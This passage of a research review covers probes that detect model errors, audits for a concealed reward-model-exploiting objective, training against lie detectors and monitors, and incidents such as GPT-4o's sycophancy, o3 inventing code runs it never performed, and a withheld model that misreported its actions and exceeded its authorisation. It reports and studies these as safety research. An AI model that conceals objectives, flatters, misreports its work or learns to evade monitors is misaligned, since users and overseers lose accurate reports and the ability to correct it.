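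The two models also produced different kinds of error. A cue switches the sleeper agent into writing flawed code, so a probe can succeed by detecting the switch without judging the code. The RLHF-trained model was small and attempted hard problems, so many of its wrong programs were probably ordinary mistakes. Training made these mistakes harder for people to spot, but the reward did not require the model to represent them as mistakes.

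Wen and colleagues conclude that methods that detect deliberately implanted deception may not detect misleading output that arises unintentionally. Their result supports this, but they tried only one family of probes, so the activations may still have contained a usable sign of error.

### Detecting invented facts

Probes do much better when researchers train them on many examples of the error they want to find. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet checked these details in thousands of long answers by searching the web, and the probes learned from its labels. The simple version uses the formula above. A stronger version also trains adapters, small additions to the model's weights that make errors easier to detect.

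The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison method, semantic entropy, generates several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

| Test material | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Simple probe, AUROC | Probe with adapters, AUROC | Errors caught by the probe with adapters at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, as in training | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
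| Short trivia answers, as in training | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Long medical answers, not in training | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Mathematics, not in training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes did as well on medical answers as on the kind of text they were trained on. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, an individual annotator caught only about 20% of the errors. The two results are not directly comparable, because the annotators had to find errors of every kind, while the probes only had to classify details that Claude had already picked out. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that a model's activations often contain signs of an error that a reader of the same answer would miss.

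The mathematics result is more surprising, because a solution can be wrong without containing an invented name or date. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader sign of correctness. The result is also relevant to the failure that Wen and colleagues reported, because it shows that a probe can sometimes detect ordinary reasoning mistakes.

Claude's labels were imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels. An error that both Claude and the probe missed would not have counted against the probe.

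The method also covers only some of the errors in factual answers. For example, a model can credit a real scientist with a real discovery that somebody else made, without inventing the person or the discovery. The labels sometimes covered such errors, but the probes were not designed to detect them.

Obeso and colleagues also tried using a probe to stop a model from answering when it was likely to be wrong. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but a threshold strict enough to meaningfully reduce invented facts also blocked about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for practical use.

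### Probes on unfamiliar models

A probe's direction usually has no meaning in another model, because two models can store similar information in different places. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B each have 1,024 heads in the same arrangement. In both models, certain heads behaved distinctively when the text contained an invented detail, but they were in different positions, and the correlation across matching positions was only 0.04.

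One solution is to have a familiar model read the unfamiliar model's text. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and tested each probe on text from the other models. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probed model's own text. The probe uses the reading model's activations and none of the writer's, so its output is more like a well-informed reader's judgement of the finished text than a measurement of the writer's internal state.

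Obeso and colleagues used probes on one model to check text written by another. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did worse on text written by larger models. The researchers think that small models may lack the knowledge to recognise some of the correct statements. The probes on larger models also had more trainable parameters, which may explain part of their advantage. If the first explanation is right, this method will be weakest for checking a model with more knowledge than any trusted model available.

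LEMON, the monitor that Bar-Shalom and colleagues built, uses the unfamiliar model's attention patterns. It ignores the order of the heads within each layer, so it does not depend on a particular head being in a particular place. The researchers tested how well it detected invented facts and successful attempts to make a model produce prohibited content, without labelled examples from the model under test. Across 16 models and six datasets, it outperformed every alternative, beating the strongest by up to 14 AUROC points, and added less than 8% overhead to text generation. The 14 points measure its gain over a competing method, so a developer would still need some checked answers from a new model to find out how many errors LEMON misses there.

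### An audit for a hidden objective

A model can also give acceptable answers while following an objective its developers did not intend. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how Anthropic tested in 2025 whether auditors could uncover such an objective.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and research papers describing these biases, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new biases described in a prompt. The researchers take this as evidence that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models favour. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

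Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and the fourth could only send it prompts and read its answers.

| Team | What it used | Result | Working time | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internals and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Internals, outputs and training data | Found the objective | 11 hours | 31 |
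| 3 | Outputs and training data | Found the objective | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Outputs only | Did not find it | More than 14 hours | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the training texts that activate it most strongly. One auditor in New York gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. Within 90 minutes, the auditor had used one of these features to find the made-up documents. Most of the auditor's colleagues were in California and not yet awake, so the organisers moved those who had not seen the solution into a separate team.

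The same discovery could have been made from the training data alone, so this is not a clear success for examining the model's internals. Marks and colleagues later gave the same sentence to a small text-search model that had no access to the audited model. Although the made-up documents were only 0.01% of the main training data, one of them came 20th in the search results, high enough for a person to reach it in a few minutes of reading.

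The model's internals were more useful when the investigation started from an example of odd behaviour. In one answer, the model said that wedding rings are often made of gold and needlessly added gold's atomic number. A text search starting from such an example usually fails, because the example does not resemble an article about reward models. But a feature linked to the biases was active in that answer. It was also active 96% of the time at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, even in ordinary conversations. Here the autoencoder did seem to reveal a connection inside the model that was not apparent from the texts.

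The model's outputs also contained useful clues. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. With one opening, 11% of continuations mentioned RLHF or reward models. The team used clues like these to search the training data. Marks and colleagues later had the model complete passages describing an AI assistant from the outside, and 11.4% of the completions revealed key information about the biases.

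Team 3 had the model's weights but never examined its internals, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the training data. The data probably decided success in this game, though the teams also differed in size and background. We can't tell whether access to the internals would have been enough without the data, because no team had one without the other. The game also favoured teams with the data because the documents stated the secret outright, which real training data may never do.

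### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used the same made-up documents but trained the model with DPO.

Before the model was trained to conceal its objective, an automated interviewer could often get it to admit that it was following reward-model biases. After that training, admissions fell almost to zero, even when the interviewer had been told what the model was hiding. Having the model complete passages about an AI assistant also failed, although this method had worked on Anthropic's model.

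The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on the ordinary version of Llama. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies, they found one that was active when the model exploited a bias. This included when the model gave a country's population for no reason, added needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. The feature was also active on the made-up documents.

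This is better evidence that examining internals helps than the original game was, because the outputs revealed almost nothing and the autoencoder had never been trained on the documents. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. The same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text in the ordinary Llama model, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the answer.

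Later tools train a model to report on itself. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes one method, which adds a second persona to the model to review each answer and pass or fail it. Kutsyk and Zieliński report that this method detected the problem 96% of the time in a Llama version of the auditing game.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's experiments show how unreliable self-reports can be on unfamiliar models. They tested an existing tool that is trained on models with known hidden behaviours and then used to question new models. Its success rate ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour and on how the new model had been trained. Where it failed, it confidently described the wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. They then trained a separate reporting tool for each model, using a direction in that model's activations.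 This method gave at least some correct reports for all seven behaviours they tested and roughly halved the rate of fabricated reports. But it needs the model's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Using a probe as a reward

If a probe can detect invented facts, developers could use its score to train the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this at Goodfire with Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model. Two probes find factual claims in the model's answer and estimate which are false. The model then reconsiders each suspect claim and keeps, withdraws or corrects it. Two more probes score the result, and reinforcement learning rewards good corrections and withdrawals. All four probes were trained on labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.

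The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of this came from using the probes while the model was answering:

- Putting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 points.
- The corrections and withdrawals themselves accounted for 13 points.
- The trained model made fewer false claims even without this help, which accounted for 10 points.

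Correcting answers this way with the untrained model gave a reduction of about 31%, so a developer could get much of the benefit without training on a probe.

The probe that estimates which claims are false had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. The full system also had to locate the claims. 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of the false ones. The model corrected 22% of the false claims the system caught and properly withdrew another 36%.

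The probes also ranked corrections better than the model did when asked to grade them in words. Choosing among 256 attempts with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing with the model's own grades. The model's activations evidently contained information about quality that it could not express when asked. Scoring the first 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

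In another test, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini compare 1,000 pairs of answers from the original and trained models for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which they present as reassurance that training had not changed the model's style. The result also matters for training by preference, because comparing whole answers did not detect an improvement that Gemini found when it checked the claims one by one. However, the improvement was only 10%, so a single pair would often have contained little difference to notice.

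Gemini produced both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the 58% is not a fully independent measurement, although the researchers did check samples by hand.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

In an essay on intentional design, Goodfire argues that interpretability can show what a piece of training data would teach a model by default, so developers can intervene before the model learns the wrong lesson. Without this information, they have to train the model, examine its behaviour and try again.

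Critics want to keep interpretability tools out of training so that developers can still use them as held-out checks. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) warns that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. A model trained against a monitor may learn to satisfy it while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports some models that did this and others that stayed honest. A good score from a monitor used in training is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a monitor kept out of training.

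*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends research on using internals in training without endorsing the practice. It calls such work a normal part of safety research, notes that several groups have done it, and says it is unclear whether training the most advanced models this way would do more good than harm. A commenter replied that the objection was to selling the technique to leading AI companies, because people would need interpretability as a "held-out test set for alignment". Much of the disagreement is about when to apply the technique. Small experiments do not prevent interpretability tools from being used to check an advanced model, and without such experiments nobody will know how quickly a monitor loses its value when used in training.

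To guard against this loss, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. They conclude that, in this case, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but accept that this could change with more training. When they later ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, the probes selected good corrections equally well. That is encouraging, but the training lasted only 360 steps.

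### When training with a detector increased honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this kind of training works. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information the model has been given. In one example, a company's finance chief asks a chatbot about rumours of a problem, and the deceptive answer denies an incident recorded in the chatbot's instructions.

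The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the data, then simulated raters who preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time if the probe missed it, but strongly preferred the truth if the probe caught the lie. They trained models on these preferences, mainly an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, and GPT-4o judged how often the results were deceptive. Three of the trained models show the range:

| Training method | Lies caught by the probe | Deceptive answers after training |
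|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, deception rose sharply when the probe caught fewer than around 70–75% of lies, and models became overwhelmingly deceptive. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic probes.

The strength of the KL penalty also made a large difference. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty left roughly 90% of answers deceptive, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. When the probe caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. A strong penalty should help only if the starting model is honest, as these models largely were.

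Cundy and Gleave recommend probes that catch more than 90% of lies, training on fixed answers, and a strong KL penalty for moving away from a trusted, honest model. They are unsure whether this would work for much larger models. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, but these models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, and developers now often train reasoning models with a very weak KL penalty.

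The study made honesty harder to learn than Goodfire's experiment did. The simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth, so a perfectly optimised model would still have lied whenever the probe could not detect it. Prasad and colleagues rewarded corrections that the probes classified as accurate, and no rater favoured falsehoods. Real preference training probably falls between the two, since raters seldom prefer falsehoods as such but do favour some qualities that can accompany them.

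Cundy and Gleave also advise developers to keep a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. To be useful, it should differ substantially from the training probe, because a second probe trained on the same labels and layer would probably miss the same cases.

Even a well-chosen held-out observer loses value with repeated use. Suppose a developer keeps retraining a deceptive model, and each new version has a 5% chance of passing the observer's check while remaining deceptive. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass. A developer who releases the first version that passes has selected for models that the check misses, even though the check was never part of the reward.

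## Evidence from deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that had done well in user testing. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

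OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, its staff could tell from early use that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Several observers had examined the update before its release:

| Observer | What it looked at | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
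| A small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | They seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in long hands-on sessions | Some said it felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers were uneasy about the model but did not name sycophancy as the problem. The model's other results were good, and OpenAI overruled the testers, mainly because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

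This case only partly fits the claim about blind spots, because people could recognise the flattery in the answers. But a thumbs-up records only whether a user liked an answer, and flattering answers are easy to like. The expert testers, who considered a broader question, came closer to finding the fault than the automated evaluations did, because none of those evaluations tested for it.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreement, as Sharma and colleagues had found in preference data. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

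OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The shopping experiment in *RLHS* found the same weakness in immediate ratings.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training. Neither statement includes data on whether these changes worked.

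### Actions that o3 had not taken

Also in April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often claimed to have done things it had not done. This version could not run code, yet it described running Python programs, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When testers questioned these claims, o3 often defended them with more invented details. Transluce then used another AI model to hold many more such conversations, and found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than its GPT models did.

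Before answering, o3 writes a long chain of reasoning that users do not see. One proposed explanation for its false claims is that whoever scored its answers in training did not see this reasoning either. Mentioning a computer check makes an answer look more reliable, and a rater who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the check took place, like the rater in the CUDA example.

This explanation is correct only if the scoring rewarded such claims, the raters or grading models lacked a record of what o3 did, and no other part of training penalised the false claims enough to stop them. OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training for outsiders to check any of these conditions.

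Transluce suggested other possible causes. Training that rewards correct answers may do little to encourage a model to admit that it cannot do something. The o3 model also lost access to its earlier reasoning as a conversation continued. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, it could not check that reasoning and may have made up a plausible account. If so, the model and the raters both lacked the evidence they needed.

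Some false claims are also unlikely to win approval. In one exchange, o3 implied that it had needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. Few users would prefer that it take longer. o3 may have been imitating human writing, since a person given the same task might truthfully have mentioned a weekend.

A developer could test the hidden-work explanation by training two copies of a model and showing raters a record of actions for only one of them. If that copy made far fewer false claims, the raters' limited view would be a likely cause of the other copy's false claims.

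### A custom model in a public vote

A different dispute that month concerned Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model. Meta had entered an experimental version in LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, where it came second overall. This version was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta released for download. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version often gave long, cheerful answers full of emojis. The public version later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

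The votes accurately recorded which answers people preferred, but they were votes on the experimental version, and it was a mistake to treat them as a measurement of the public one. The difference between the two versions' rankings shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for voters, but not which version was more accurate.

LMArena can adjust its rankings for style. It calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the adjusted version adds a term for differences in style:

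P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + w × style difference)

The style difference includes the length of the two answers and how many headings, bold phrases and lists they use. The weight w, estimated from the votes, measures how strongly these features correlate with winning. Suppose model A beats model B in 73% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of 1 point. If A's longer answers account for 0.6 points of this, the adjusted gap is 0.4, and A's expected share of the votes would be 60% if both models wrote in the same style.

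When LMArena began adjusting its ranking for answer length and formatting in 2024, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. With the same adjustment, the experimental Llama 4 model fell from second place to fifth.

Adjusting a ranking for length and format does not make it a ranking by correctness. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and the adjustment then removes some of the credit for real quality along with the credit for padding. It also corrects only for the features it counts, so if voters miss a false statement, they will still miss it when both answers have the same length and format.

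### How often models endorse what users did

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. They reported that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions "49% more often than humans".

The 49 is a difference in percentage points. For general requests for advice, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reports endorsement rates of 39% for human advisers and 77% to 94% for the models, which averaged 87%. That average is about 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high, whereas a 49% increase would have brought the human rate to only 58%. According to Stanford's news article on the study (2026), the 49 combines these requests with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A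 percentage increase can't be calculated for those posts because the human rate was 0%.

These rates exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. Such answers were the majority from every model and from the human advisers. The second row of the table, calculated from the preprint's counts, includes them.

| Answers counted | Endorsed by human advisers | Endorsed by the models, on average |
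|---|---|---|
| Only those that took a clear position | 39% | 87% |
| All answers | 12% | 25% |

The models still endorsed users about twice as often as humans did, but the gap shrank to 13 percentage points. The human answers came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, and may be blunter than a friend's advice.

For the Reddit test, the researchers chose 2,000 posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases, which is about chance, so it is unclear from this figure alone whether they were flattering the authors or judging poorly. To find out, the same models would also need to be tested on posts whose authors were in the right. If they sided with nearly all of those authors, they would at least be distinguishing between the two groups.

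A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent. On average, models endorsed 47% of the statements on which they took a clear position. The rate was 22% for a small Qwen model and 71% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5's rate was 57%, but it took a clear position so rarely that it explicitly endorsed only about 4% of all the statements.

### Whether users prefer flattery

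Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

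After the live conversation, people who had talked to the supportive chatbot were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Developers who train on such ratings would reward the chatbot that left people less willing to repair a relationship.

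The experiments had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer support to condemnation, which is a weaker finding than a preference for flattery over balanced advice. A chatbot told to disapprove of everyone is also a poor adviser, since some participants may have behaved reasonably.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary advice. Its 1,500 participants were given decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

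The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, and its tone was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Even so, among people who had initially leaned in opposite directions, final choices were 0.22 standard deviations closer together for those who used the chatbot than for those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

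The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this effect but did not push people's choices measurably further apart than having no chatbot. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people discount a chatbot's flattery and still learn from the information it provides. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. People who used AI at least once a week also moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users, which fits the idea that people learn how much to discount the flattery. This is consistent with the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which well-informed raters can correct for a model's habits.

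The two studies seem to disagree about what users want, but they compared different levels of flattery:

| Study | Less flattering chatbot | More flattering chatbot | Which one users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproved of the user's actions | Endorsed users about as often as commercial models | More flattering |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | About as sycophantic as the average commercial model | Far more sycophantic than commercial models | Less flattering |

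In both cases, people preferred the chatbot that was closer to existing products. If that holds generally, training on users' approval would favour models that flatter about as much as today's do. The GPT-4o update is a counterexample, since its test users liked a version that OpenAI judged too flattering. People may reward more flattery when clicking thumbs-up than they would choose after having a whole conversation and making a decision. The tasks also differed, and someone who wants accurate help with an investment may still want reassurance after a quarrel.

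Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, and found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones. This is evidence against the idea that competition for users is making chatbots steadily more flattering. Approval may still create pressure in that direction, because developers may have been working against it, as OpenAI said it would after April 2025. The comparison used only each model's first reply, so it couldn't detect whether a model becomes more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

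### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model release because of its own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was due to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

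Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model did only what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. A user who sees only the finished work may not notice either fault. Transluce had also found that o3 misreported its own actions.

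OpenAI gave the tests priority over its release schedule, as it had promised after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. But the public accounts don't include results from user trials of GPT-6.1 Astra, so we can't tell whether OpenAI acted on the tests despite favourable ratings, as it should have done in 2025. The accounts also leave out how the evaluations worked and whether people, programs or other models judged the results.

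In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company that chooses its own tests and pass mark can also change them when a delay becomes expensive. Outside auditors would help only if they had suitable evidence. If they saw only the model's finished answers, they could miss the same faults as its users.

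### What incidents leave out

A public failure rarely has a single identifiable cause. OpenAI named at least three changes in the GPT-4o update: the new feedback signal, the use of memory and more recent data. To measure the effect of each change and combination, the company would have to train and test eight versions of the model, one for each subset of the changes. It has not published such a comparison. The new feedback signal is a plausible cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

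Outsiders cannot run the comparison because they don't have the training data or the reward signals. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquires its data. For o3, the company said only that the data included public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers.

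Incidents also enter the public record only when someone notices them. Suppose that 20 updates make models more flattering and another 20 make them worse at reporting their own work. If users notice nine in ten of the flattering updates but only one in ten of the others, the record will contain 18 cases of flattery and two of misreporting, though the faults were equally common. A fault that nobody could detect would not appear at all. Public incidents are therefore a poor way to estimate the size of raters' blind spots.

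The record is equally incomplete about training that went well, because developers do not publish investigations of updates in which user feedback made a model more accurate. OpenAI does say that this feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Tests of many models, like those by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann, do not require anyone to have noticed a failure first. But they compare finished products whose training differed in many ways, so they can show how common flattery is but not what causes it. To find the cause, researchers need versions of the same model from before and after each stage of training. The developers of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 have published such versions, but the makers of the most widely used chatbots have not.
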